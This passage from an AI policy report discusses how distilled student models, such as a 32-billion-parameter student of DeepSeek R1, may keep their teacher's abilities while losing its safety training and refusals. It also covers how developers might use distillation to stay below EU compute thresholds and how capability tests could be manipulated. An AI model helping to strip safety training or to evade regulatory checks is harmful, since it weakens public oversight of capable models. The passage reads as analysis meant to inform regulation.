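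If the teacher's weights are public, anyone can already examine it and use its abilities, so a student adds less to what the public can do. The student can still make those abilities available to many more people. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, while its 32-billion-parameter student can run on one consumer graphics card.

Evaluators who find that a teacher refuses harmful requests cannot assume that its students will too, however thoroughly they examined the teacher. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns that students can keep strong coding abilities while learning "little, if any" of their teachers' safety training. It gives no data, and the Forum's members have a commercial interest in discouraging others from copying their models. But the claim is plausible, since a student that trains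 only on solved programming problems sees few examples of refusal. CTGT's financial student likewise showed no detectable trace of its teacher's political censorship.

Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* suggests that using a large teacher to keep a student below the threshold may not work in the EU, which can also classify models by their capabilities. But someone has to choose which of the many models below the threshold to assess. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more in practice than its legal status as a presumption suggests, because it gives an office with limited staff a clear cutoff. He thinks regulators have probably relied on being able to watch a few leading companies, which becomes harder as more companies produce capable models. Capability tests could replace compute as the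 trigger and would identify a capable student however it was trained, but they cost more than counting compute, can't be run before training and are easier for a developer to manipulate.
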